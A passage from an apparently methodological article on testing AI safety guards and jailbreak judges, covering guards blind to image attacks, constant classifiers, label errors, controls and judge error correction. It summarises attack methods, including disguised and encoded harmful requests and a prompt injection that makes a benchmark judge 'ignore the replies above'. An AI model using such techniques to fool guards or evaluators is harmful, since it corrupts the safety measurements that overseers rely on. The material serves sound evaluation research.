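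Both guards flagged 0 of the 300 pictures because they never received them. Neither guard accepts images, and the harness dropped the picture before calling them, so they received only the neutral sentence. Lowering the threshold or training the guard on more attacks would not help, because the guard has to receive the picture or text extracted from it. The counts alone don't prove this explanation, since a very permissive guard could also let 300 pictures through. With a commercial guard that testers can't inspect, the same result would leave both explanations possible.

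The harmless requests are just as important for interpreting GuardReasoner-VL's results. It blocked 99 of 100 harmful pictures, and a guard that blocks everything would have blocked all 100. But it blocked only 11 of 100 ordinary harmless pictures, so it does not simply block everything.

How much harm results from a guard's blindness to pictures depends on the target model. Qwen3-VL-8B refuses most of these requests on its own, and its ASR with no guard was 3% for text and 6% for pictures. With rates this close to zero (a floor effect), no difference in ASR could have shown that a guard was blind to pictures. The experimenters reported the guards' block counts for this target, which is possible because a text guard's decision doesn't depend on the model behind it. Block counts avoid the floor effect, but they don't measure how much harm the guard prevents.

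Pixtral-12B is more compliant. With no guard, its ASR was 45% for text and 60% for pictures. WildGuard cut the text ASR to 0% but left the picture ASR at 59%. With Llama Guard 3, the rates were 9% for text and 61% for pictures, and with GuardReasoner-VL they were 1% and 2%. WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, the two text guards, were in effect null guards on pictures.

### How many of the refusals came from the guard

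A pipeline with a blind guard can still refuse nearly everything, because the target model also refuses. On a third target, InternVL3-8B, the pipeline with GuardReasoner-VL refused 100 of 100 harmful pictures, and the pipelines with the text guards each refused 91. GuardReasoner-VL produced 99 of its pipeline's refusals, but the text guards produced none, so all 91 refusals in each of their pipelines came from InternVL3-8B.

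Separating the two kinds of refusal takes no extra runs. When one of these guards blocks a request, the harness returns a fixed message and never queries the target model. Counting exact copies of that message gives the guard's refusals, and a judge counts the target model's refusals among the remaining replies. Then

guard's share = guard's blocks / (guard's blocks + target model's refusals)

ACEA's attributed defence rate divides by all rounds instead.

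The count of the guard's blocks is exact, but the count of the model's refusals depends on a judge and seems less consistent. InternVL3-8B refused 75 of the harmful pictures with no guard and 91 with a blind guard, which should have changed nothing. The ASRs of the two runs are within a point of each other, so the difference probably comes from what was counted as a refusal.

The paper's title comes from applying this calculation to WildGuard in three situations. One uses the pictures. The other two use text attacks that disguise a harmful request as a different kind of task, with two types of disguise and two target models, and vary which text WildGuard receives.

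| What WildGuard received | Guard's blocks per 100 | Target model's refusals per 100 | Guard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neutral sentence (the request was in a picture) | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The disguised request, as the attacker sent it | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

The guard, target models, harmful requests and judge were the same throughout. The experimenters decided on this analysis after collecting the data, which normally weakens a result, so they used it to write down two predictions for 20 further combinations. Both predictions held. A complete repeat of the disguised-text runs gave nearly the same counts.

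Like ACEA's attributed rate, WildGuard's share of the refusals counts refusals whether or not they prevented anything. The ASRs for the disguised attacks give a better idea of what WildGuard prevented. Across the four combinations of disguise and target, they ranged from 39% to 60% with no guard and from 25% to 48% with WildGuard reading what the attacker sent. By the earlier formula, 1 − G/N, WildGuard stopped between 16% and 39% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which is less than its 41–45% share of the refusals.

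### When the harness gives the guard the answer

In the 99% row of the table, WildGuard received the plain request behind the disguise, which a deployed guard would never have. Given the plain request, it reduced the ASR to 1% in all four combinations. On InternVL3-8B with one of the disguises, WildGuard appeared to cut the ASR by 56 points, from 57% to 1%. When it received what the attacker sent, the cut was 9 points.

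An evaluator can give a guard this help by accident. A benchmark record often holds both the original harmful request and the disguised version that the attacker sends, and the harness may build the guard's input from the wrong one. *0%, 45%, or 99%* finds the conditions for this mistake in the reference code of ECSO, a defence for models that accept images. The code builds every stage from a single prompt field, so it can't distinguish what the attacker sent from what the benchmark recorded. The paper also checks four other harnesses and a widely used benchmark, which stores the two texts side by side without marking which is which. It demonstrates the risk but finds no published result that the mistake inflated.

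For ECSO, the mistake accounted for most of the apparent benefit. ECSO asks the target model whether its own reply was harmful. If the model says yes, ECSO has it describe the image in words and answer again without the image. ECSO runs only when the input includes an image, so the experimenters attached an unrelated one. On Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, ECSO lowered the ASR for one of the disguises by 63 points when its later steps received the plain request, but by only 3 points when they received the disguised request, a drop that could be due to chance. On the two open models, ECSO changed the ASR by between −7 and +4 points when its later steps received the disguised request, and none of the four changes was statistically significant.

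The experimenters had expected the harm check to be responsible, since it makes the defence's decision. They tested this by giving the plain request to one step at a time. Giving it to the harm check or the image description step made no significant difference. The effect came from the final step, which writes the new answer, and only for one of the two disguises. With the plain request in that step, the target model was answering a direct harmful request instead of the attack, and it had been trained to refuse such requests.

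Neither stub would reveal this fault, because a stub gives the same answer whatever text it receives. The simplest check is probably to log the exact text that reaches the guard and compare it with the text that reaches the target model. Any difference should also exist in deployment.

### Guards that rank inputs but never fire

A guard's threshold can also make it a constant classifier. Most guards give each input a score between 0 and 1 and flag it if the score passes a threshold, often 0.5. Testers often summarise the scores with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen benign input. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the threshold. If every attack scores 0.3 and every benign input scores 0.1, the AUC is 1, but a guard with a threshold of 0.5 never flags anything.

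An informal comparison of ready-made guards on three sets of indirect injections found one guard that flagged nothing and two that flagged everything. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 had a mean AUC of 0.73, so it ranked attacks above benign text more often than not. At a cutoff of 0.5, however, it flagged nothing, and its F1 was 0.00 on all three sets. Two older guards, published by deepset and fmops, flagged everything and reached an F1 of 0.67, which is the score for always flagging on balanced data. Choosing by F1 would therefore have favoured the two older guards, although they are not useful at any π.

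A guard that ranks inputs well but never flags anything needs a different cutoff. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared 15 guards by setting each one's cutoff so that it flagged 1% of the benign inputs. At that setting, the larger Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% of one set of injections in AgentDojo's tool outputs, but only 10.4% of those in BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code. These results favour the guards because Liu chose each cutoff on the same benign inputs used for the test, whereas a deployer would have to choose it in advance.

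Fixing the false-positive rate at 1% also makes near-constant behaviour easy to spot, because discrimination is then recall minus one point. PIGuard caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, so its discrimination fell from +94 points to +1. ProtectAI's second version caught 0.5% of the injections in AgentDojo, which is below the 1% rate at which it flagged benign outputs. Good results on one benchmark therefore don't show that a guard can respond to the inputs of another.

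Several guards erred in the other direction at their default cutoffs, flagging benign text. PIGuard gave its highest possible score, 1.00, to a tool output that contained only a notice that a password had been updated. JasperLS, an early guard, flagged 99.9% of ordinary benign text and 78.5% of AgentDojo's benign tool outputs. It would have stopped 97.9% of the tasks with no attack present, because an agent's task usually involves several tool outputs and a single false alarm stops the task. Its scores still distinguished some attacks from benign text, since it caught 23.4% of the AgentDojo injections when the cutoff was raised to allow 1% false positives.

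Liu left the deepset and fmops guards out of the comparison because they flagged every benign chunk of README text (the documentation that accompanies software projects). Excluding a guard that gives the same answer to everything is reasonable, but Liu's other results suggest that README text is an unreliable test for this. False positive rates on ordinary text did not predict the rates on tool outputs. Prismor flagged 57.7% of ordinary text but 6.5% of AgentDojo's tool outputs, and ProtectAI's second version flagged 1.2% of emails but 30.1% of the tool outputs. A guard that gives the same answer on one kind of text may not do so on another, so it's better to run the check on the kind of input the guard will screen.

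### When the labels are wrong

All of these scores assume that the labels are right. Liu collected benign tool outputs by running AgentDojo's own correct sequence of tool calls for each task. These runs involved no language model and no planted attack, so every output is benign by construction.

For the injected outputs, Liu planted attacks in the environment and ran the same calls again. Not every call reads a place where Liu planted an attack, so each output has to be labeled as containing one or not. Searching the outputs for the attack's exact text fails on AgentDojo, which reformats tool outputs and moves the line breaks in longer passages. The search then misses the attack, so it labels the output benign.

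Suppose 400 of 1,000 outputs contain an attack and the search misses 100 of them. A perfect guard flags all 400, but the 100 missed attacks are labelled attack-free and count as false alarms, so its measured false-positive rate is 100/700, or 14%. The missed attacks also raise the measured accuracy of a guard that never flags anything from 60% to 70%.

Liu's repair, differential replay, compares each output with the output of the same call in the clean environment and counts it as injected if the two differ. This doesn't depend on how AgentDojo formats text, but it requires an unchanged environment to give the same output every time. A timestamp or random ID would make a clean output look injected. Running the clean version twice and confirming that no output differs would be a suitable negative control.

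### Guards that recognise the dataset

When a benchmark combines attack-only datasets with benign-only ones, a guard can guess the correct label just by recognising which dataset an input came from. Such a guard gives the same answer to every input from a given dataset, yet its discrimination across the whole benchmark can be +100 points.

Fomin tested for this with classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. In the usual test, where the training and test prompts come from the same datasets, a classifier on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin trained it on all the datasets but one and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset, the AUC fell to 0.912. Another classifier identified a prompt's source dataset 96.6% of the time, so the information needed for the shortcut was available.

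Datasets with a single label explain only part of the gap. Fomin found that a gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets that contain both attacks and benign prompts. Standard methods for discouraging shortcuts, such as reweighting the training examples, didn't close it. Leaving a dataset out of training shows how much a guard's score depends on having trained on similar data, but it doesn't identify what the guard relied on.

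The alternative is to choose benign inputs that resemble the attacks. In *WAInjectBench*, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) matched inputs by type of text, pairing malicious comments with ordinary comments from Reddit and GitLab, and malicious emails and messages with real ones. They argue that a low false-positive rate then indicates that the guard is responding to the attack and not to the type of text. That holds only if the guard's recall is also high, because a guard that never flags anything has a false-positive rate of zero.

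### Known attacks as positive controls

Suppose a guard flags none of 20 injected web pages. The attacks may be too subtle for it, or it may not be working at all. A quick test is to add a few well-known attack strings that any working guard of this type should flag. If it flags them, the guard is running, its score can pass the cutoff, and the harness can parse its output. If it doesn't, the zero on the web pages can't be interpreted until someone finds the fault.

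Zhang and colleagues found a fault of this kind in their own work. They determined a guard's verdict from the probabilities it assigned to the words for "safe" and "unsafe" where its answer should appear. One guard outputs two line breaks before its answer, so their program read the wrong position and reported a block rate of zero for a guard that blocks almost everything. To catch this error in later runs, they recorded the combined probability of the two words. This total should be close to one where the guard is about to answer, and a much lower total means the program is reading the wrong position. They also ran every guard on harmful requests in plain text as a positive control, since both of their guards block nearly all such requests.

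A guard that flags a known attack may still miss the attacks in the test, even if it was trained on them. PIGuard's training data contains 53 of the 62 attack instructions from the InjecAgent benchmark, as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside tool outputs and set the cutoff for 1% false positives, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with an instruction it had trained on and 55.8% of those with one it hadn't. A control string should therefore appear in the same surroundings as the test attacks, such as the middle of a long tool output. If the guard flags the string by itself but misses it there, the surroundings caused the miss.

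The requests in pictures are a strict version of this control. Each picture contained harmful words that WildGuard had blocked 100 times out of 100 as text, so neither the guard's training nor the subtlety of the request could explain why it blocked none of the pictures.

Testers can also run a guard on fixed texts, without an agent. Singh and Srinivasa (2026) did this in *Where Agent Defenses Fail* with PromptGuard, the scanner in Meta's LlamaFirewall, and reported the results separately from their agent experiments. The separation makes sense because this kind of test shows how a classifier responds to text it is given directly. In a running agent, the same text may reach the classifier in pieces or not at all.

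### Shuffled labels and matched lengths

A positive control checks that a guard can respond. The score also needs negative controls, which show how high it would be if the guard's answers were unrelated to the labels.

One way to check how much of a guard's F1 could come from the mix of labels alone is to shuffle the labels at random and score the guard again. When Goehausen and Sousa did this with Gate's predictions, the AUC fell to 0.51, close to chance, but the F1 was 84.44%, the same as a guard would get on their data by flagging every input.

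The exact match with the baseline is odd. Gate's F1 on the real labels was about 98.6%, so it must have flagged about 73% of inputs, roughly the share that were attacks. By the formula 2πq / (π + q), its F1 on shuffled labels should then be about 0.73. A guard that flags everything would score 0.84. Perhaps the program picked a new cutoff after shuffling, since without a signal the cutoff that flags everything gives the best F1.

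Goehausen and Sousa also take the result as confirmation that Gate didn't benefit from leakage, meaning test inputs that were effectively in its training data. The check can't show that, because shuffling breaks the link between predictions and labels however the guard arrived at its predictions. A guard that had memorised the test set would fall to chance too. A better test is to retrain the guard on shuffled labels and see whether it still beats chance on held-out data. They describe this version but don't include it in their routine check. Shuffling the labels after the guard has made its predictions is still a useful test of the scoring program, because a program that gave a high AUC for random labels would be faulty.

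A shuffled-label baseline can also be too easy to beat. Zhang and colleagues investigated why guards miss encoded attacks, in which the attacker transforms the text of a harmful request. A guard might fail to decode the request, or decode it and let it through anyway. They trained a probe to separate harmful from harmless requests in plain text, then applied it to two guards' activations on encoded requests. They reasoned that if the probe still worked, the guard had probably decoded the content. For each of 19 encodings, they compared the probe's score with its scores on shuffled labels.

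The probe beat the ordinary shuffle on 17 of the 19 encodings for Llama Guard 3 and on 12 for WildGuard. But the harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and this difference remains after encoding, so a probe that responded only to length would also beat the shuffle. A second shuffle exchanged labels only between requests of similar length, which preserved the link between length and harm. The probe beat this shuffle on only 6 encodings for Llama Guard 3 and 7 for WildGuard.

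To check independently that this was an improvement and not just a stricter rule, they asked the general-purpose models related to the two guards to decode the texts. Those models never succeeded on 12 and 14 of the encodings, respectively. Assuming that a guard can't decode what its related model can't, any sign of decoding on those encodings is a false positive. The ordinary shuffle produced at least 10 such false positives for Llama Guard 3 and at least 7 for WildGuard, while the length-matched shuffle produced 1 for Llama Guard 3 and 3 for WildGuard. The remaining false positive for Llama Guard 3 had been the most striking result in their first analysis, in which the guard seemed to understand 77% of the encoded requests and blocked none of them. Further controls eliminated it. Matching for length can leave other superficial differences between the two groups.

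They applied the same idea to the guards' block rates by testing how well a rule based only on length could do. The rule blocks the longest requests (or the shortest, if that works better) until it has blocked as many as the real guard did. On one encoding, Llama Guard 3 had a discrimination of +53 points, and the best length rule reached +21. On another, WildGuard had +44 and the length rule +34, so most of what looked like recognition of harm could have come from length. This comparison is more demanding than either stub because a length rule's answer depends on its input.

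Their last control tests the effect of the wording around an attack. Each encoded request came with a short sentence saying that the text was encoded. A guard might react to that sentence alone, so they also put it in front of harmless plain-text requests. For one encoding, WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 of these harmless requests but only 25 of 100 encoded harmful ones. Without this control, the 25 blocks would have looked like partial success against the encoding.

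## Whether the judge can record a success

A judge can be a constant classifier too. *Basic test*, a page in the documentation of garak, an open-source program that scans language models for vulnerabilities, deliberately runs one. It pairs a model called Blank, which answers every prompt with an empty string, with a judge (garak calls it a detector) called always.Pass, which marks every attack as failed. The program reports that the model passed on all 80 replies.

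This run confirms that the program can load its parts, send prompts, collect replies, pass them to a judge and write a report. It provides no evidence about safety because it used no real model, attack or judge, yet its result has the same form as that of a real model that resisted every attack. The same judge could also end up in a real test by accident, because garak uses its constant judges partly as placeholders for working ones that developers should supply. A developer who forgot to replace this judge would get a perfect score for any model.

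The opposite judge, always.Fail, is more useful for interpreting a zero. It records a success for every reply, so the ASR should be 100%. A lower ASR means that successes are getting lost between the judge and the final count.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied ordinary defects rather than attacks and found a fault of this kind in the automatic check for an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The check reported no failures in 100 test conversations, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The judge, a language model, had flagged many of the problems. Across 220 conversations, it noted a suspected bug in 125, but none of these counted as a failure because the check never read the judge's notes or scores. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule in the code. Replacing the judge with always.Fail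 would have exposed the missing connection, because the check would still have reported no failures.

### How the judge's errors change the ASR

Even when the harness counts every verdict, the verdicts can be wrong. Sensitivity (Se), which guard testers call recall, is the share of true successes that the judge records as successes. Specificity (Sp) is the share of true failures that it does not record as successes.

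Let p be the true share of attacks that succeed. Out of n attacks, pn succeed, and the judge records Se × pn of them. The other (1 − p)n fail, and the judge wrongly records a share 1 − Sp of those. Adding the two and dividing by n gives

observed ASR = Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also writes this as a straight line in p:

observed ASR = (1 − Sp) + (Se + Sp − 1) × p

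The line starts at 1 − Sp, the reported ASR when no attack succeeds. Its slope, Se + Sp − 1, has the same form as a guard's discrimination, but with recorded successes in place of blocked attacks.

A judge that never records a success has Se = 0 and Sp = 1, and one that always does has Se = 1 and Sp = 0. A judge that ignores the reply and records a success with probability q has Se = q and Sp = 1 − q. In all three cases Se + Sp = 1, so the slope is zero and the observed ASR does not depend on p.

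If Se and Sp are known, solving for p gives a correction:

p = (observed ASR + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this method in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language models used as judges.

When Se + Sp = 1, the formula divides by zero. When the sum is only slightly above 1, small errors in Se and Sp produce large errors in p, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the margin of error can grow sharply. The formula also gives a negative rate whenever the observed ASR is below the judge's false-alarm rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to a classifier with 96.8% specificity and set the estimate to zero whenever the observed rate fell below 3.2%.

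An observed ASR of zero is the worst case because, as *Catching One in Five* points out, no correction can recover the true rate from it. If the judge never raises false alarms, the corrected rate is 0 / Se, which is zero whether the judge catches 95% of successes or 5%. If it does raise them, the corrected rate is negative. Interpreting the zero requires checking separately whether the judge records successes when there are some.

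### Seven judges on the same replies

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, tested judges from recent papers on the same set of replies. They sent 520 harmful requests to each of two models, Llama-2 and Llama-3, with an optimised string of characters attached. One researcher labelled all 1,040 replies by hand under written criteria and counted 48 successes, or 4.6%. The table covers six of their eight judges and one that they tried but left out. The last four columns are calculated from their counts.

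| Judge | Successes caught (of 48) | False alarms | Observed ASR | Se | Sp | Se + Sp − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 6.3% | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 6.5% | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 39 | 8 | 4.5% | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o, 1–5 rating, no criteria | 32 | 16 | 4.6% | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.65 |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 3.2% | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.56 |
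| OpenAI Moderation | 13 | 45 | 5.6% | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| ToxiGuardrail (left out) | 0 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

OpenAI Moderation, a general filter for harmful content, comes within a point of the true attack success rate (ASR) because its 35 missed successes and 45 false alarms nearly cancel out. Llama Guard 3 missed only 3 successes, but its 20 false alarms put its ASR further from the truth. The HarmBench classifier, which a benchmark team trained to recognise harmful replies, missed 21 successes and raised 6 false alarms. Ranking these three judges by the accuracy of their ASR gives the opposite order to ranking them by how well they tell successes from failures. GPT-4o with a 1–5 rating gets the ASR exactly right because its 16 misses and 16 false alarms cancel out.

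Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either. A judge that never recorded a success would agree with the human labels on 95.4% of these replies, more than the 92.3% on which OpenAI Moderation agrees.

The errors cancel only for this mix of successes and failures. If OpenAI Moderation's error rates stayed the same, it would report an ASR of 4.5% when no attack succeeded and 9.0% when 20% did. It could also make a useless guard look good. Many of its false alarms were refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons, which it flagged because it processes the reply without the request. If a guard blocked only the 45 attacks behind the false alarms and returned a message that OpenAI Moderation did not flag, the observed ASR would fall from 5.6% to 1.3%, but every real success would still get through.

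ToxiGuardrail is close to being a real-life always.Pass. It looks for toxic language, but most of the successful replies gave harmful instructions in ordinary language. Wan and colleagues noticed the problem because they could compare its verdicts with labelled successes. Without those labels, an ASR of 0.3% would have looked like evidence that both models were very robust.

The table also shows that a small slope makes the correction sensitive to small errors in Sp. For Llama Guard 3, the correction necessarily returns the true 4.6%, because Se and Sp come from the same replies. If the estimate of Sp were one percentage point too low or too high, the corrected rate would be 3.6% or 5.6%. For OpenAI Moderation, the same errors would give 0.2% or 8.7%. A specificity estimated from a few hundred labelled failures could easily be off by that much.

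A judge's cutoff matters as much as a guard's. The GPT-4o judge that rates from 1 to 5 counts a 3 or higher as a success. If only a 5 counts, as in some published work, the measured ASR drops from 4.6% to 1.3% on the same ratings.

All of this treats one person's labels as the truth, though Wan and colleagues call them a reference. Some disagreements come from different definitions of harm. When asked for fake news, Llama-3 wrote an absurd story about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged it for violence, while the HarmBench classifier treated it as parody. A judge's sensitivity depends on what the experimenter means by success, which many papers don't define. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on attacking models and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only 5 developed their own. But flagging a refusal is an error that different definitions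 of harm don't explain.

### Error rates change with the data

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them assumes the judge behaves the same way on every target model. The HarmBench classifier did not behave the same way on Llama-2 and Llama-3. By Wan and colleagues' counts, it caught 17 of 22 successes on Llama-2 but only 10 of 26 on Llama-3, where most of its misses were replies to requests for misinformation such as fake news or fake reviews. Correcting the observed Llama-3 ASR of 1.9% with the error rates from Llama-2 would lower it to 0.9%, further from the labelled rate of 5.0%.

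The same classifier did far better in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026), where it caught 97.4% of successes. Gao used 596 replies that the HarmBench team had collected to validate the classifier, which probably favored it. Three small general-purpose models, prompted as judges, caught 64.8%, 17.4% and 5.9% of the successes in the same set. By Gao's figures, about 45% of the attacks had succeeded. The classifier's verdicts would have given an ASR of roughly 53%, and the three models' verdicts roughly 36%, 8% and 3%. Gao didn't tune the three models' prompts, so better wording might have helped.

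Gao suggests multiplying the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of recorded successes that are real. This would lower the 3% to 2.7%, which corrects for false alarms but not for missed successes.

Sensitivities this low can easily produce a false zero. Suppose 10 of 100 attacks succeed, and the judge raises no false alarms and misses successes independently of one another. A judge that catches 5.9% of successes will miss all ten 54% of the time, and one that catches 17.4% will do so 15% of the time. For a judge that catches 97.4%, the chance is negligible.

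In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tried to separate the effect of a judge's method from that of the model that runs it. Mu tested six judges on two sets of human-labelled replies, one of 400 including refusals and one of 330 without refusals, of which 73 are successes. Five of the judges are sets of instructions for a general-purpose model, and Mu ran all five on the same model. The sixth, HarmBench, uses its own classifier.

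The best judge on both sets was JADES, which breaks the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second, with false-alarm rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. StrongREJECT, which first checks for a refusal and then rates how convincing and specific the reply is, came second with 89.5% and 93.0%. HarmBench followed, with 88.3% on the first set. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed with 85.5% of the labels on the second set, but a judge that never recorded a success would have agreed with 77.9%. More than a third of the successes that JailbreakBench's judge recorded were false alarms.

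The ranking may be biased, as Mu acknowledges, because each set of replies comes from a team that also designed one of the judges. The first set comes from the team behind JADES, but JADES also ranked first on the other team's data, which is somewhat reassuring.

The other team, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), had already tested several judges on the same 330 replies in *JailMeter*, mostly using GPT-4o-mini as the judge model. The true success rate was 22%. One judge, which searches for refusal phrases and then applies Llama Guard, had a sensitivity of zero, meaning it caught none of the 73 successes. Its accuracy was 77.88%, exactly what a judge would get by recording no successes. JailbreakRadar's judge caught 72 of the 73, but its published precision implies that it recorded about 305 of the 330 replies as successes, an ASR of 92%.

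Part of that range comes from different definitions of success. Huang and colleagues count only complete, on-topic answers, whereas JailbreakRadar also counts partial ones. But a complete answer to a harmful request should count under almost any definition, so this difference can't explain the zero. Huang and colleagues attribute the zero to the irrelevant material that jailbreaks add to a reply, which can distract a judge from the harmful part.

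StrongREJECT's results depend heavily on the judge model. With GPT-4o-mini, it caught about 26% of the successes and had an F1 of 37.5%. With Mu's judge model, its F1 on the same set was 85.0%. Mu changed the model but kept the criteria, which Huang and colleagues had considered too abstract and blamed for the misses. Readers therefore can't look up a judge's sensitivity if a paper names only the judging method.

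### Successes that didn't happen

False alarms can't produce a false zero, but they can make a null-guard run look valid when none of its attacks worked. A common source is the empty jailbreak, a reply that doesn't refuse but contains little of use. Souly and colleagues introduced StrongREJECT in 2024 partly to deal with such replies. According to Gao, they showed that many attacks with high reported ASRs produced empty jailbreaks.

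More recent work has measured how much an attack can damage the model's answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two attacks that split up a request and disguise the reply, using difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without an attack, but 49% under one and 32.3% under the other. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. A judge that checks only whether the model complied would score these attacks the same.

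An attack can also change the request itself. Huang and colleagues re-tested 11 jailbreaks with a judge that compares the reply with the original request, and some had much lower ASRs than their inventors had reported. These jailbreaks restate or break up the request, and the model sometimes answered the altered version without fulfilling the original.

Repeated attempts make a false success more likely. If a judge records 2% of failures as successes, an attacker who tries 100 variations of a prompt and stops at the first recorded success has an 87% chance of recording one even if every attempt fails (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a human audit in which judges did no better on average than a coin flip on the kinds of replies that attacks produce. It attributes some of the published gains from best-of-N, an attack that relies on repeated sampling, to judge errors.

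The simplest negative control for false alarms is to replace the target model with one that gives the same harmless reply to everything. The judge should then record no successes. Even an empty reply can catch a common fault, which is counting any reply without a refusal phrase as a success. The refusal-phrase judge that Wan and colleagues tested looks for 37 phrases, such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot". An empty string contains none of them, so this judge would give garak's Blank model, which returns only empty strings, an ASR of 100%.

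A constant reply can also defeat a more sophisticated judge if someone designs it to. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, submitted "null models", which return the same text whatever the question, to three benchmarks of general helpfulness judged by GPT-4. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where the judge picks the better of two replies, their best null model had a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model at the time. The null model also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench.

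The text imitated the format of the judge's prompt. It told the judge to ignore the replies above, then supplied a fake question ("Output nothing") and two empty answers. The judge evaluated these instead of the real question and replies. Because the two answers were identical, it chose the one in the first position, which carried the null model's label. Constant replies that only praised themselves won less than 1% of the time, so a judge that passes a test with ordinary constant text may still fail against text designed to exploit it.

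This was a prompt injection against the judge. Jailbreak benchmarks face the same risk because the judge must read the target model's output. Huang and colleagues list it as an unsolved weakness of their judge. An attacker would want such text to make the judge record successes, but a developer who wants a low ASR could use it to hide them.

### Giving the judge a success to find

The positive control for a judge is a reply that should count as a success. The simplest version uses a canary, a unique string that can't plausibly appear by chance. When the attacker is trying to extract a secret, such as the invented account numbers in ACEA's chatbots, the secret itself serves as the canary.

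To test the judge, the experimenter puts the canary into a reply and checks that the judge records a success. garak includes a test model, Repeat, which sends back the last message it received, so a prompt that contains the canary produces a reply that contains it. That reply passes through the whole harness before reaching the judge. Running Blank afterwards provides the matching negative control, because its empty reply contains no canary.

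Canaries give almost perfect specificity, but exact matching would miss altered copies, such as the coded leaks that neither the filter nor the scorer could detect in Deep and colleagues' experiment. It's therefore worth also planting the secret in altered forms, such as spelled out with spaces, split across two messages or translated into a simple code. If the judge misses one of these forms, a score of zero doesn't rule out leaks in that form. An agent test's checker can also miss a disclosure, so the equivalent for an agent is to carry out the forbidden action by script.

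Most jailbreaks have no secret to search for, so testing the judge requires a labelled set that contains true successes. A random sample will contain few of them when attacks rarely work. At Wan and colleagues' rate of 4.6%, 100 replies would contain about five successes, too few to distinguish a sensitivity of 60% from one of 90%. Stronger attacks or less guarded models can supply more, although replies from different models may be easier or harder to judge. People must also label replies that the judge rejected. A team that checks only the recorded successes will find false alarms but no misses, and will have nothing to check when the ASR is zero.

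As a positive control, Huang and colleagues gave their judge 100 harmless instructions, such as how to make a scrapbook, with full answers from GPT-4. The judge recorded all 100 as completed requests. This test would catch a judge that can't recognise a complete answer, but always.Fail would also score 100%. The answers also lack the clutter that jailbreaks add, which Huang and colleagues think misleads other judges.

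Human labellers also need to be tested on replies known to be harmful. Before two annotators labelled replies for Gao, they completed a calibration round that included 12 such replies. One recognised all 12 and the other recognised 11.

### Answers from a model without safeguards

Even with a labelled set, evaluators have to decide how good an answer must be to count as a success. Two AI companies do this by comparing the answer with what the attacker could have got from a model with no safeguards.

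Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested guards that look for requests to help with cyberattacks. To create difficult cases, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite each harmful request as part of a story. The rewriting could make a request harmless, and a guard should let harmless requests through. They therefore also gave the original request to a version of Gemini without safety training. An attack counted as a success only if it got past the guard and a judge model found the reply at least as harmful as that version's answer.

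Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic score jailbroken replies with points. A model without safeguards answers each of eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a language model turns the answers into a list of key facts. A jailbroken reply succeeds if it earns at least half of the unsafeguarded model's points. In tests of their final system, people made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. One attack succeeded on more than five of the eight questions, and none succeeded on all eight.

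That last zero depends on the 50% threshold. A reply with 45% of the points counts as a failure, although it might still help someone. Anthropic paid a bonus for replies that reached 75%, so the grading recorded more than pass or fail. Publishing how many replies fell just below 50% would show whether a slightly lower threshold would have produced any successes.

The unsafeguarded model also provides a positive control. The experimenter can ask it each question a second time and submit the new answer as if it came from a jailbreak. The judge should record a success. This control seems particularly worthwhile under Google's rule, because two equally harmful answers differ by chance, and a strict judge might reject the new one up to half the time. The share of new answers the judge accepts would estimate its sensitivity to a complete success.

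Outside researchers rarely have access to such models, but they can remove the refusals from an open one. Wan and colleagues did this to Llama-2 and Llama-3 by editing the models' internal activity. The eight judges' ASRs on the resulting replies ranged from 66% to 97%. Nobody labelled these replies, so the true rate is unknown. The lowest figures came from OpenAI Moderation, which also had the lowest sensitivity of the eight on the labelled replies.

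### When there is no verdict

The judge sometimes refuses, times out or writes a paragraph instead of the expected "yes" or "no". If the code divides the number of "yes" verdicts by the number of attacks, it counts each of these cases as a failed attack without raising an error. Always.Fail won't expose this fault, because its verdicts are always in the right format.

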